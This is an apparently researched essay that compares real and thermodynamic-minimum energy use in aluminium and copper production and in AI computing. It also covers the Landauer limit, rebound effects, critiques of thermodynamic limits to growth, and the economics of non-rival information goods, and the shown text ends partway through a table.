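Most metals occur in rock as compounds with oxygen or sulphur, which a factory has to break up. The least work this takes is the difference in Gibbs free energy between the products and the starting materials. Gibbs free energy is, roughly, the part of a substance's energy that can do chemical or electrical work at constant temperature and pressure. Chemists have tabulated it for thousands of compounds, so finding a minimum mostly means looking up numbers and subtracting.

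Aluminium smelters start from alumina, a compound of aluminium and oxygen. Splitting enough alumina to yield 108 grams of aluminium takes at least 3,165 kilojoules. Smelters also feed in carbon, which combines with the oxygen to form carbon dioxide and supplies 1,183 of those kilojoules. The remaining 1,982 kilojoules work out to about 5.1 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per kilogram of aluminium. The U.S. Department of Energy (2013) adds 0.49 kWh of heat to stop the reaction from cooling itself and 0.39 kWh to deliver the metal molten at 960 °C, which brings the minimum to 5.99 kWh per kilogram.

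Without carbon, the minimum would be 9.03 kWh per kilogram of aluminium. Using carbon lowers the minimum for electricity, but supplying the carbon takes at least 4.1 kWh per kilogram of aluminium, most of which is the energy in the carbon itself. The minimum for total energy is therefore slightly higher with carbon than without it.

The minimum depends only on the starting material and the product, so a new process for turning alumina into aluminium can't lower it, but a different starting material can. Scrap aluminium has already lost its oxygen, and figures in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Bandwidth Study on Energy Use and Potential Energy Saving Opportunities* (2017) imply that the best recycling plants use about 0.9 kWh per kilogram.

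### Actual use and minimum use compared

A 2026 analysis compared actual energy use for 123 materials, taken from an engineering reference book by Michael Ashby, with minimums calculated from chemical tables. Most of the minimums lie between a few megajoules and a few tens of megajoules per kilogram (one kWh is 3.6 megajoules). The figures below, from the same analysis, cover four common materials.

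| Material | Energy used today (MJ/kg) | Thermodynamic minimum (MJ/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 |
| Carbon steel | 13 | 6.6 |
| Aluminium, without carbon | 76 | 29 |
| Copper | 37 | Below zero |

The reference book's figures make industry look less efficient than it is, because they count the fuel that power stations burn rather than the electricity that factories receive. A fairer test uses best practice, which *World Best Practice Energy Intensity Values for Selected Industrial Sectors* (Worrell, Price and colleagues, 2008) defines as the most efficient process in commercial use anywhere in the world. By that standard, making iron and aluminium takes at most about twice the minimum energy, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio.

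Progress slows partly because each further saving needs more equipment, such as extra stages to recover waste heat. Savings can also be hard to achieve where energy use is far above the minimum. Titanium producers, for example, still use an energy-intensive process because every attempt to replace it has failed.

### Aluminium, step by step

In a smelting cell, an electric current passes through alumina dissolved in a bath of molten cryolite, a fluoride salt. Liquid aluminium collects at the bottom, while the oxygen combines with carbon blocks that carry the current into the bath. The electricity needed depends on two numbers:

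kWh per kilogram = 2.98 × voltage ÷ current efficiency

The 2.98 comes from the electric charge on an aluminium ion, so it is fixed. Current efficiency is the share of the current that produces metal. It was 75 to 78 per cent in the first commercial cells of the late nineteenth century, which used more than 40 kWh per kilogram, and now exceeds 96 per cent in the best cells. Nearly all the remaining savings must therefore come from lower voltage.

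A typical aluminium smelting cell used 18.5 to 19 kWh per kilogram of metal in 1948 and 12.9 to 13.5 in 1999, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. In late 2020 the Norwegian company Hydro tested 20 full-size cells of a new design for 75 days and measured 12.27. Energy use fell by about 0.7 per cent a year between 1948 and 1999, but by only about 0.3 per cent a year between 1999 and Hydro's test, even though the second rate compares a typical cell with an exceptional one.

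*Recent Research in the Field of Smelting Cell Energy Balance* puts the minimum slightly higher, at 6.34 kWh, and reports that the cells still turn about half of their energy input into waste heat. Some of this loss is useful. Molten cryolite corrodes almost anything, so engineers let enough heat escape through the walls to freeze a protective crust on the inside, which melts if the cell is insulated too well.

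Dupuis (2019), in *Second Attempt to Break 10 kWh/kg Energy Consumption Barrier*, used computer models to see how far redesign could reduce energy use. The design combines a wider cell, which has less outer surface for each kilogram of metal it makes, with copper conductors, thicker insulation and a gap of only 2.5 centimetres between the carbon blocks and the liquid metal. Together these changes reduce energy use to 10.0 kWh per kilogram, but the cell has not been built. Dupuis also had to cut the current by 30 per cent from an early version of the cell that used 12.85 kWh per kilogram. Since output is nearly proportional to current, a smelter would need over 40 per cent more cells to produce the same amount of metal, so the design replaces a little energy with a lot of capital.

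The U.S. Department of Energy also estimated a "practical minimum" of 7.9 kWh per kilogram. This estimate is speculative and assumes that every promising technology in development succeeds. Even the department's figure for existing technology, 11.7 kWh, is lower than what Hydro measured three years later in cells it called world-leading.

| Aluminium smelting | kWh per kilogram | Saving on the world average |
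|---|---|---|
| World average before Hydro's pilot plant, per Hydro | 14.1 | none |
| Best cells measured by Hydro | 12.3 | 13% |
| Paper design by Dupuis | 10.0 | 29% |
| "Practical minimum" of the U.S. Department of Energy | 7.9 | 44% |
| Thermodynamic minimum with carbon | 6.0 | 58% |

A perfect smelter could therefore make about 2.4 times as much aluminium as the average one with the same amount of electricity. Growth in aluminium output of 3 per cent a year would cancel out that improvement in 29 years, and growth of 30 per cent a year would do so in a little over three.

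Refining the ore into alumina offers proportionally larger savings. American refineries used about 7.3 kWh for each kilogram of aluminium eventually produced, against a minimum of 0.13. The minimum is low because the main steps dissolve the alumina in hot caustic soda and then crystallise it again, and the second reaction reverses the first. Refineries still have to heat all the liquid and then roast the crystals at around 1,000 °C to drive off water. The best refineries use about 3.8 kWh. Adding refining and the energy in the carbon to the best smelting figure gives about 21 kWh, roughly twice the corresponding minimum of 10.

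World aluminium production more than doubled between 2000 and 2024. Hasanbeigi and Springer (2025), in *Aluminum Climate Impact 2025*, found that the industry's total energy use kept rising because demand outpaced modest gains in efficiency. Recycling saves far more energy than better smelting, but scrap comes from products made years ago. If products last 15 years and output grows by 3 per cent a year, old products can supply at most 64 per cent of the metal for new ones. At 30 per cent growth, that share falls to 2 per cent, so nearly all the metal has to come from ore.

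### Copper and the rock around it

The thermodynamic minimum energy for producing copper is negative, because its main ores are sulphides and burning off the sulphur releases more energy than freeing the metal requires. For the simplest copper sulphide, the reaction could in principle supply about 1.7 megajoules of work per kilogram of copper. The minimum energy needed to separate the copper from the surrounding rock is small. Yet producers use about 37 megajoules per kilogram of copper.

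Much of this energy goes into breaking rock. The average grade of mined copper ore, meaning its copper content by weight, has fallen from about 2 per cent in 1900 to about 0.5 per cent. Mines now have to dig up about 200 tonnes of ore for each tonne of copper, up from 50, and grind all of it finely enough to free the mineral grains. The grains then go to a smelter as a concentrate of around 30 per cent copper, whatever the ore's grade, so poorer ore takes more energy to mine and grind but no more to smelt.

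Fizaine and Court estimated in 2015, from data on 34 metals, that the energy needed for a tonne of metal rises as the grade falls, in proportion to

1 ÷ grade^0.6

Halving the grade would then raise energy use by about 50 per cent. The energy used for mining and grinding alone rises more steeply, at least in proportion to the amount of rock. Calvo and colleagues found in 2016 that grades at the copper mines they studied had fallen by about a quarter in ten years. Energy use rose by 46 per cent while production rose by 30 per cent, so each tonne took about 12 per cent more energy. Fizaine and Court's formula would predict 19 per cent, which suggests that better equipment offset part of the effect of lower grades.

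The geologist Brian Skinner proposed in 1976 that this gradual rise in energy use would end in a sudden jump at a grade of about 0.1 per cent. At that point, mines would run out of separate copper minerals and have to break down ordinary rock chemically. Skinner thought that little copper lay between the grades of ore and of ordinary rock. Estimates of the jump range from a hundredfold to a thousandfold. A hundred times today's energy use would be about 1,000 kWh per kilogram of copper.

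The barrier is a hypothesis about rock that nobody has had a reason to mine, so its position and height are uncertain. Mining is also still some way from reaching it. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper so far, and geologists put total resources, including undiscovered deposits, at 5 to 6 billion tonnes. One rough projection is that the poorest ore in use would contain about 0.15 per cent copper once people had mined more than 5 billion tonnes. Mines now produce about 23 million tonnes a year. Extracting another 5 billion tonnes would take almost 70 years if production grew by 3 per cent a year, and 16 years if it grew by 30 per cent a year.

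### Aluminium in place of copper

An economy that runs short of copper ore can use aluminium for electrical wiring, copper's largest use, instead of extracting copper from ordinary rock. An aluminium wire conducts 61 per cent as well as a copper wire of the same thickness, so it needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current with the same losses. But aluminium is less than a third as dense as copper, so the thicker wire weighs only half as much. Making half a kilogram of aluminium takes about 38 megajoules, almost exactly as much as making the kilogram of copper it replaces.

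Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors and transformers wound with it are about 1.3 times larger than those wound with copper, which most factories could accept but a car designer might not. Aluminium makes up about 8 per cent of the Earth's crust and is a main ingredient of common minerals, so it doesn't face anything like Skinner's barrier.

Prices already reflect the possibility of switching. Copper passed $13,000 a tonne on 6 January 2026, a record at the time, and Argus, which reports on commodity markets, found that financial investors were buying aluminium contracts because they expected manufacturers to substitute it for copper. These purchases don't show how much copper manufacturers had actually replaced. Argus also reported that aluminium supply was constrained because Chinese producers were close to a government cap of 45 million tonnes a year and European producers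 had trouble finding affordable electricity. Replacing copper with aluminium therefore eases a shortage of good ore but increases demand for power.

### What AI can change

Smelters already use advanced control systems. *Chalco Zhengzhou Develops 7th-Gen Aluminum Electrolysis Control System, Enhancing Efficiency and Stability*, from the metals news service SMM, describes one from the Chinese producer Chalco that monitors cells continuously, adjusts the distribution of current and controls the alumina concentration more precisely. SMM reports a "breakthrough increase" in current efficiency in industrial use. But where current efficiency is already 96 per cent, even raising it to 100 would save only 4 per cent of the electricity.

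Better control could save more energy by making riskier cells practical. Dupuis warns that a cell designed to use as little energy as possible is more sensitive to disturbances, because it has little spare heat. A controller that predicted trouble and corrected it within seconds might keep such a cell stable where human operators could not. This would cut energy use from 12.3 to 10.0 kWh per kilogram, or by almost a fifth. That figure is a projection from a computer model, whereas Hydro measured its result on redesigned cells in operation.

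New materials could help too. Dupuis's design relies on an insulating material that withstood sodium vapour in a 48-hour laboratory test, but the lining of a smelting cell has to last 2,500 to 3,000 days. AI can produce candidate materials much faster than anyone can test them for that long. In 2023, Google DeepMind used machine learning to predict about 380,000 stable crystals, most of which nobody had made. Even if a laboratory can make one of these crystals, its stability alone doesn't show that it would survive years in molten cryolite or that a factory could produce it cheaply by the tonne. Faster simulation and accelerated ageing tests could shorten the testing.

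Aluminum smelters have wanted an anode that doesn't burn away since the nineteenth century, because cells would then give off oxygen instead of carbon dioxide. If AI found a suitable material, the anode would remove a major source of emissions but raise the minimum electricity use from 5.99 to 9.03 kWh per kilogram of aluminum, because carbon would no longer supply part of the energy. Engineers have proposed a cell that would offset this increase by reducing other losses, so that it would use about as much electricity as the best cells do today.

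AI probably has more scope to save energy in copper production, where actual use is far above the minimum. Sensors that rejected barren rock before the mill ground it would save energy on every tonne. Better exploration might save more, since ore with 1 per cent copper needs half as much digging and grinding per tonne of copper as ore with 0.5 per cent. Neither improvement would reach a chemical limit for a long time, but the gains from exploration are limited by how many rich deposits exist.

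### A kilogram of metal and the service it provides

People want aluminium and copper for what they do, such as carrying electricity or holding a drink. The energy behind such a service is

energy per kilogram × kilograms per unit of service

For a given starting material and product, chemistry sets a lower limit on the first term. The second term depends on design, and engineers can often reduce it by far more than a smelter could reduce the first.

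Doubling the voltage of a power line halves the current needed to deliver the same power. Losses in a wire depend on the square of the current, so the wire can have four times the resistance, and therefore a quarter of the metal, without wasting any more electricity. That is a larger saving than the factor of 2.4 between average and perfect smelting, and it requires no improvement in smelting. But higher voltages need taller towers and more insulation. By one estimate for overhead lines, beyond about 500 kilovolts the extra steel takes more energy to make than the thinner wire saves.

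Sometimes a different material removes the need for a metal. Telephone companies replaced the thick copper cables between cities with glass fibres, which carry far more calls. A chemist in 1970 could have correctly calculated the minimum energy needed to produce a kilogram of copper and still have been wrong about how much energy it would take to make the cables for a future long-distance network. There is less scope for such substitution in bridges and houses, because their materials have to carry weight.

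## The energy cost of computation

Glass fibres could replace copper cables because telephone customers wanted their messages carried and did not care which material carried them. But messages still need a physical medium, and computers still use electricity and give off heat. Computing, like smelting, therefore has a thermodynamic minimum energy use. The best aluminium smelters use about twice their minimum, while the best AI chips use millions of times theirs.

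### The Landauer limit

A bit is a memory cell that holds either 0 or 1. Suppose a cell is equally likely to hold either, and a computer resets it to 0. The cell had two possible states before the reset and has only one afterwards. Entropy rises with the logarithm of the number of arrangements, so the cell's entropy falls by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. By the entropy law, the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy, which at a temperature *T* takes

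least heat per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Erasing one bit of information at 300 K requires at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. This minimum is called the Landauer limit, after the physicist Rolf Landauer, who published the result in 1961.

Overwriting a gigabyte means erasing 8 billion bits, which takes at least 2.3 × 10^-11 joules. That much energy could lift a speck of dust weighing a millionth of a gram by about 2 millimetres. Ordinary memory chips use about 5 × 10^-12 joules to read or write a single bit (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*). Writing a gigabyte therefore takes about 0.04 joules in practice, 1.7 billion times the minimum.

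The minimum also depends on how predictable the old data are. *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?* (Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues, 2023) sets out the modern version of the limit, in which the minimum heat is proportional to the fall in the memory's entropy. If each bit is 0 nine times out of ten, the minimum is 47 per cent of what it would be if 0 and 1 were equally likely, and it falls to zero if every bit is already 0.

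Cooling the computer doesn't reduce the total minimum energy needed. At 3 K the limit is a hundredth of its value at 300 K, but a perfect refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move 1 joule of heat from 3 K to surroundings at 300 K, so the total for computing and cooling is the same as for computing at 300 K.

### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to operations that lose information. An adding circuit that takes in 2 and 3 and puts out only 5 loses information, because 1 and 4 would have given the same answer. If the circuit also kept the 2, it could run backwards and recover the 3.

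Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, showed in 1973 that a machine could do any computation without erasing information. The machine works out the answer, copies it to a blank memory, and then runs backwards to return its working memory to the starting state. In principle, such a reversible computer has no minimum energy use per step.

A reversible computer would still use some energy. Wolpert and colleagues point out that a computer in regular use must eventually overwrite each old input with a new one, which erases information. But a reversible computer would only have to erase its inputs and answers, however many steps came between them. A greater practical difficulty is that today's chips turn nearly all the electrical energy stored in a transistor into heat each time it switches, and recovering that energy would require a very different design.

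### What speed and precision add

Experimenters have erased bits at close to the Landauer limit, but only slowly. *Speed limit for a highly irreversible process and tight finite-time Landauer's bound* (2022) gives erasure times from a few hundred milliseconds to hundreds of seconds, whereas a transistor switches in about a ten-billionth of a second. Erasing a bit at a practical speed generally takes far more energy than the limit, as *Thermodynamic Unification of Optimal Transport* (2022) explains.

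Stochastic thermodynamics, the physics of small systems that change quickly, gives formulas for some of these extra costs. One formula for speed, applied to erasing a bit, is

extra entropy ≥ k ÷ (2 × average number of jumps between 0 and 1)

A cell that jumps once on average must produce at least 0.5*k* of entropy on top of Landauer's 0.69*k*. A shorter time allows fewer jumps, which raises this minimum. But the cell needs at least half a jump on average, so the formula never adds more than 1*k*. Stricter formulas exist, but this one accounts for very little of a gap of millions.

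Precision can require much more energy. For a process that runs steadily, keeping the variation in a current to 1 per cent of its average produces at least 20,000*k* of entropy. That figure doesn't apply directly to a chip, which repeats a cycle instead of running steadily, but it shows how far above the Landauer limit a useful device might have to stay.

Dividing a computer into separate parts can also raise the minimum energy it needs. If two cells always hold the same bit, erasing them together takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, because together they contain only one bit of information. Two circuits that each erase one cell, without using the other cell's value, need at least twice that.

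Wolpert and colleagues consider the Landauer limit almost useless for analysing real computers, because nearly every practical constraint raises the energy required above it. They report that ribosomes, which read genetic instructions in living cells, use no more than about ten times the limit. The extra energy use is therefore unavoidable but not always large, at least for a slow and simple computation.

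### Where the energy goes in a chip

Ho and colleagues give typical energy costs for modern chips, which the table compares with the Landauer limit for one bit. A femtojoule (fJ) is 10^-15 joules.

| Operation | Energy | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Switching a logic gate | 0.1 to 100 fJ | 35 thousand to 35 million |
| One calculation with 16-bit numbers | 150 fJ | 52 million |
| Moving one bit across a chip | 600 fJ | 210 million |
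| Reading one bit from separate memory | 5,000 fJ | 1.7 billion |

Moving data takes more energy than calculating, because the chip has to charge and discharge its wires. This energy rises with the length of the wire and the square of the voltage. Lowering the voltage from 0.6 to 0.1 volts would cut it by a factor of 36, but transistors at very low voltages leak current and make errors.

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient conventional chips could become if engineers made transistors and wires as small as seems feasible. Their central estimate is about 200 times the efficiency of NVIDIA's H100, a leading AI chip of 2022. The uncertainty is a factor of about five either way, which gives a range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times. Efficiency had been doubling every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years.

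### How much room is left in 2026

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a Forethought research note, looked beyond conventional chips and estimated how many calculations per joule the Landauer limit allows. A calculation with 8-bit numbers takes in two of them and puts out one, so it loses about 8 bits, which they rounded up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. At the Landauer limit, one joule can erase about 3 × 10^20 bits, which gives a maximum of 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule. They put current chips at about 10^13 calculations per joule, so the maximum is roughly three million times higher.

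The starting figure still holds for the newest hardware. NVIDIA rates a 100-megawatt data centre full of its Vera Rubin chips, now in full production, at 7 × 10^20 calculations a second with 8-bit numbers, or 7 × 10^12 per joule for the whole site. The chip alone performs almost exactly 10^13 per joule, based on NVIDIA's rating and the power of 1.8 kilowatts that *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*, from Tom's Hardware, reports. These are peak ratings, and AI systems typically reach about half of them, so the gap in practice is closer to seven powers of ten.

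Energy efficiency at a fixed precision has improved more slowly than the headline ratings. With 16-bit numbers, the H100 manages about 1.4 trillion calculations per joule and the new chip about 2.2 trillion. That is a 1.6-fold gain in four years, compared with the 2.8-fold gain the earlier trend would have given. Much of the rest of the headline improvement comes from using shorter numbers, now as short as 4 bits, and they can't keep getting shorter for long.

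The upper end of the range is even less certain. If a practical design had to erase 1,000 bits per calculation instead of 10, the 6.5 powers of ten would fall to 4.5. Reversible computing could raise the figure, but nobody has built a competitive reversible machine.

### Better algorithms

A chip's efficiency determines how many calculations it can do per joule, but not how many a task needs. Better algorithms reduce the number needed, and the gains from better algorithms and more efficient chips multiply.

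Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used results from 38 tests to place 179 AI models on a single scale of capability. They assumed that

capability = a × ln(training computation) + b

They estimated *a* at 0.168 by comparing larger and smaller models that Meta had trained with the same methods. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which they attributed to better algorithms. The computation needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year. This estimate is loose because it ranged from 1 to 50 depending on which of Meta's models they used. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracked the model that used the least computation at each level of capability, estimated a yearly factor of 16 to 60.

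Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). On Vera Rubin hardware running at half its rated speed, 10^26 calculations would use about 8 million kilowatt-hours, enough to smelt some 560 tonnes of aluminium. At Davidson and colleagues' limit, the same calculations would use about 1 kilowatt-hour.

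Thermodynamics sets no minimum for the number of calculations that a task needs. Davidson and colleagues guessed that software could still improve by about 13 powers of ten. They got five of these by comparing a hypothetical future model, trained with 10^29 calculations, with the 10^24 or so that a human brain performs while growing up. They added 4 to 12 more because people study little and the brain's evolved design is poor. Models trained with 10^26 calculations use only two powers of ten more than the brain. If those models are roughly as capable as a person, the same reasoning gives 6 to 14 powers of ten in total instead of 9 to 17.

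For some problems, the number of calculations grows exponentially with the size of the problem under every known algorithm. If each extra delivery in a scheduling problem doubles the number of calculations, a three-million-fold gain in chip efficiency makes it possible to schedule only about 21 more deliveries with the same energy. AI can often use far fewer calculations by finding a good schedule instead of the best one.

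### Energy per query and in total

Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces of three or four characters. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) cites measurements of 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours for each token a model writes, and uses 0.0005 as a typical value. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take 0.25 watt-hours. Google's own measurement, reported in August 2025, was 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini apps, including cooling and idle machines. A 2-kilowatt kettle uses that much energy in less than half a second.

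The energy used by a median prompt is a poor guide to the energy used by AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. NVIDIA says such systems use up to 15 times as many tokens as traditional applications, and an agent that works for hours can use far more.

The International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. That was only about 0.3 per cent of the world's total energy supply. In November 2026 the agency projected that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for three quarters of the increase. This is growth of almost 16 per cent a year.

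The agency's *World Energy Outlook* attributes the current limits on growth to delays in connecting data centres to the grid and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. More factories and power lines could relieve all of these constraints, but building them takes years.

Copper could become another bottleneck. Litowitz and colleagues report that data centres used about 500,000 tonnes of copper in 2024 and may use 1.1 million tonnes a year by 2030. They warn of scarcity because a new mine takes 15 to 20 years to open, while a new generation of chips arrives every two years. But 1.1 million tonnes is only about 4 per cent of world demand, so electric cars and power grids would contribute more to a shortage than AI would. Builders can also use aluminium for much of the wiring.

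### The token budget

Litowitz and colleagues used such figures to estimate how much AI the world could use. They divided 326 terawatt-hours, the highest projection for American AI electricity use in 2028, by 0.0005 watt-hours per token. The result is 6.5 × 10^17 tokens a year, or about 225,000 a day for each person on Earth. Chicago Booth's *How Many Questions Can the World Afford to Ask AI?* converts this daily share to roughly 2,200 short questions or 225 longer ones.

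The arithmetic is right, but the answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

- The lowest projection for 2028 is 165 terawatt-hours, about half as much.
- The calculation gives all the electricity to answering users, although training takes 30 to 40 per cent. With this correction and the lower projection, the budget falls to about 73,000 tokens.
- It holds efficiency at its 2024 level. The measured range of energy per token alone would move the original figure anywhere between 56,000 and 1.1 million.
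- It leaves out data centres outside the United States, which would raise the total.

Litowitz and colleagues compared the budget with use of about 125 tokens per person per day in mid-2024, and inferred that AI was limited by a lack of installed chips rather than of electricity. They also cite an estimate for mid-2025 of 10^13 to 10^14 tokens a day, or 1,250 to 12,500 per person. This lowers the ratio of the budget to actual use from 1,800 to between 18 and 180, though the later figures may include input tokens, which take less energy than output tokens.

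They also calculate that AI uses 5 × 10^19 times the thermodynamic minimum energy per token, which makes the room for improvement look far larger than it is. Their minimum includes only the energy needed to erase the roughly 12 bits in the finished token, but a model performs about 10^12 calculations to choose that token. At Davidson and colleagues' limit, those calculations would take 3 × 10^-8 joules, compared with the 1.8 joules a token takes now. Better conventional computing could therefore improve efficiency by a factor of about 50 million. Improving it by the remaining factor of a trillion would require algorithms that need almost no calculation, or reversible computers.

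### Why efficiency has not reduced the total

The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal use, because cheap steam power spread to industries that had never used it. Economists call this a rebound effect. Whether it raises total energy use depends on how strongly demand responds to price.

Suppose the energy needed per token falls to a tenth and the price falls with it. If the price elasticity of demand is −0.5, people use about 3 times as many tokens, and total energy use falls by two thirds. If it is −1.3, they use 20 times as many, and energy use doubles. Kudela and colleagues found that ordinary electricity use responds weakly to price, with a long-run elasticity of −0.38, so efficiency usually saves power there.

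Litowitz and colleagues report that the price of a fixed level of AI performance fell a thousandfold between late 2021 and late 2024. Spending on computing has so far risen anyway. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You found that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

These figures don't isolate the rebound effect, because AI also became much more capable over the same years, and investors paid for capacity ahead of demand. Rebound is also not inevitable, since demand could respond less to lower prices once AI has taken over the tasks it does well, and a tax on electricity could offset the fall in price.

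### Whether thermodynamics rules out explosive growth

The economist Carsten Herrmann-Pillath argued in *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (technosphere.blog, 2025) that "rapidly tightening thermodynamic constraints" will prevent AI from causing explosive growth. He starts from the Landauer limit and uses stochastic thermodynamics to argue that real computers can't reach it even in theory. He also has a "hunch" that the design of large language models makes them especially wasteful.

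The physics is mostly right, but it shows only that computing will always use some energy, and the argument depends on how much. If practical constraints always kept computers from using less than 1,000 times the Landauer limit, chips could still become about 3,000 times as efficient as they are now. That would let computation grow by 30 per cent a year for about 31 years with no extra electricity and no better algorithms. If language models are unusually wasteful, there is more room to improve them.

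Faster growth in computation would exhaust the possible efficiency gains much sooner. If computation grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on it has, the 200-fold efficiency gain that Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu expect from conventional chips would offset less than four years of growth. Closing the three-million-fold gap to the Landauer limit would offset less than eleven. Growth at that rate would soon depend on new power stations, and eventually on how much waste heat the planet can shed.

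Herrmann-Pillath also argues that AI could not find the most efficient design for itself, because the problem is probably non-computable, meaning that no program could solve every case of it. He adds that an AI that tested other AIs would have to be more complex than all of them. Even if both points are correct, AI could still become more efficient. Engineers have made chips far more efficient without proving that any design was the best possible, and a simple meter can measure the power use of a complicated chip.

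His appeal to the rebound effect works against his conclusion. If cheaper computing increases use so much that total energy use rises, people are getting a great deal more computing, as forecasters of explosive growth expect. Rebound would stop growth only if the energy supply could not keep up. The rebound effect also doesn't establish how much economic output each unit of computation produces, and he gives no figure for this, although his argument depends on it.

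His last argument is that faster growth would lead companies to replace smartphones and other goods with new models ever more quickly, using more materials each time. This is a fair objection to an economy that grows by making more phones, whatever powers its computers. It is weaker where growth comes from better software for the phones people already own, since a company can copy a finished program at almost no cost.

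## Information goods and economic value without matching physical inputs

A finished program costs almost nothing to copy, and the copy works as well as the original. Economists call the program a non-rival good, meaning any number of people can use it at once without using it up. A slice of bread is rival because only one person can eat it.

### What a design adds

In *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this difference. He treated technology as a set of instructions for combining raw materials. These instructions have become far better, although the materials are the same. A century before 1990, people could get visual stimulation from iron oxide only by using it as a pigment. By 1990, manufacturers were putting it on plastic tape for video recording.

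In Romer's numerical example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. A factory with 100 workers then makes 100,000 drives a year. To make twice as many, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. If it had spent 20,000 hours and designed a 30-megabyte drive, its two factories would produce three times the original storage from twice the original inputs. The better design adds 10 megabytes to every drive, however many the firm makes.

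The value of a design therefore depends on how many people use it and what they use it for, not on the energy or matter in any one copy. The energy cost works the other way:

energy per use = energy to create the design ÷ number of uses + energy to make or run one copy

The first term shrinks towards zero as more people use the design, but the second does not.

Romer contrasted designs with a person's ability to add. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, each person can use the skill in only one place at a time, and the skill is lost when that person dies. AI makes many such skills copyable. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, training is a one-off cost that produces a non-rival good, because a company can run any number of copies of a trained model. Running each copy is a recurring cost, because it takes computer time that nobody else can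 then use. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that even someone who stole a model would have to pay to run it.

Training a model with 10^26 calculations takes 8 million kilowatt-hours. Divided among a billion users, that is 8 watt-hours each, about the energy used by 33 of Google's median text prompts. Once users average more than about 33 such prompts each, running the model has taken more energy than training it did.

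### The gap between joules and value

When Daly and Stiglitz disagreed in 1997 about how to measure output, Stiglitz gave the example of running a regression, which fits a line to data. Half a century earlier this had required "pounds and pounds of heavy calculating machines", but by 1997 a calculator weighing a few ounces could do it. The researcher gets the same fitted line from far less material, and a regression, unlike a drinks can, has no weight or shape to preserve.

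The saving in this example is very large but finite. Value can also change without any saving. For example, two researchers might run regressions with the same number of steps on identical calculators. One discovers that a common drug damages the heart, and the other finds nothing of interest. They use the same energy, but the first result could save thousands of lives.

The entropy argument for a limit on economic value has four steps:

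1. Any specified physical change, such as freeing a kilogram of aluminium from its ore, takes at least a certain amount of available energy.
2. People on Earth can use only a limited amount of available energy each year.
3. They can therefore make only a limited number of such changes each year.
4. The value of a year's output is therefore limited.

The first three steps are sound, but the fourth doesn't follow without a further premise, that each physical change or each joule has a maximum economic value. No law of physics sets such a maximum. Georgescu-Roegen's account of the "enjoyment of life" also lacks this premise.

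*Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020) calculates that growth of 2 per cent a year would reach a thermodynamic limit within a few centuries, even with fusion power, "unless GDP can be largely decoupled from energy consumption". Whether such decoupling is possible is in dispute.

The missing premise might still be true for reasons outside physics. Value per joule could stop rising because people have bodies to look after, too little time, or a limited capacity for enjoyment.

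### Hardware, bodies and time

In *Monthly Review*, Li (2026) calls it a myth that digital technology frees the economy from material inputs. Computers turn available energy into waste heat, their chips need scarce minerals, and data centres use a lot of water for cooling. These are good reasons to reject the idea of an economy of pure information. But Li also claims that greater efficiency can't correct the damage. This doesn't follow from the entropy law, since today's chips use millions of times the minimum energy the law requires.

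Meeting people's physical needs also takes energy, usually much more than their text prompts do. In a 2011 post on his blog Do the Math, the physicist Tom Murphy listed cooking, home heating and hot showers among the activities whose energy use is hard to reduce. Warming a litre of water by one degree takes 4,184 joules, so heating 50 litres by 30 degrees for a shower takes 6.3 megajoules, as much as about 7,000 of Google's median text prompts. Software can't replace the hot water, though a heat pump could cut the electricity needed to perhaps a third of that.

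Attention is finite too. Someone awake for 16 hours a day has 5,840 waking hours a year. If AI made a hundred times as many films, nobody could watch a hundred times as many, so any extra value would have to come from better films or a better choice among them. This limit applies only to information that people take in themselves. A better heat pump design, for example, benefits households that never look at the design.

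### A hundredfold increase in information goods

The effect of these limits depends on how well information goods can replace physical ones. Suppose people spend 5 per cent of their income on physical goods and 95 per cent on information goods. The supply of physical goods then stays fixed, while information goods grow a hundredfold. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the constant-elasticity formula gives the same result as it did for a scarce resource with a 5 per cent share: real consumption grows about 17-fold, and physical goods come to take about 84 per cent of all spending. With an elasticity of 2, consumption grows by a factor of

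(0.05 + 0.95 × √100)² ≈ 91

and the share of physical goods falls to about 0.5 per cent.

| Elasticity of substitution | Growth in real consumption | Physical goods' share of spending | Rise in their price after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17-fold | 84% | 280-fold |
| 1 | 79-fold | 5% | 79-fold |
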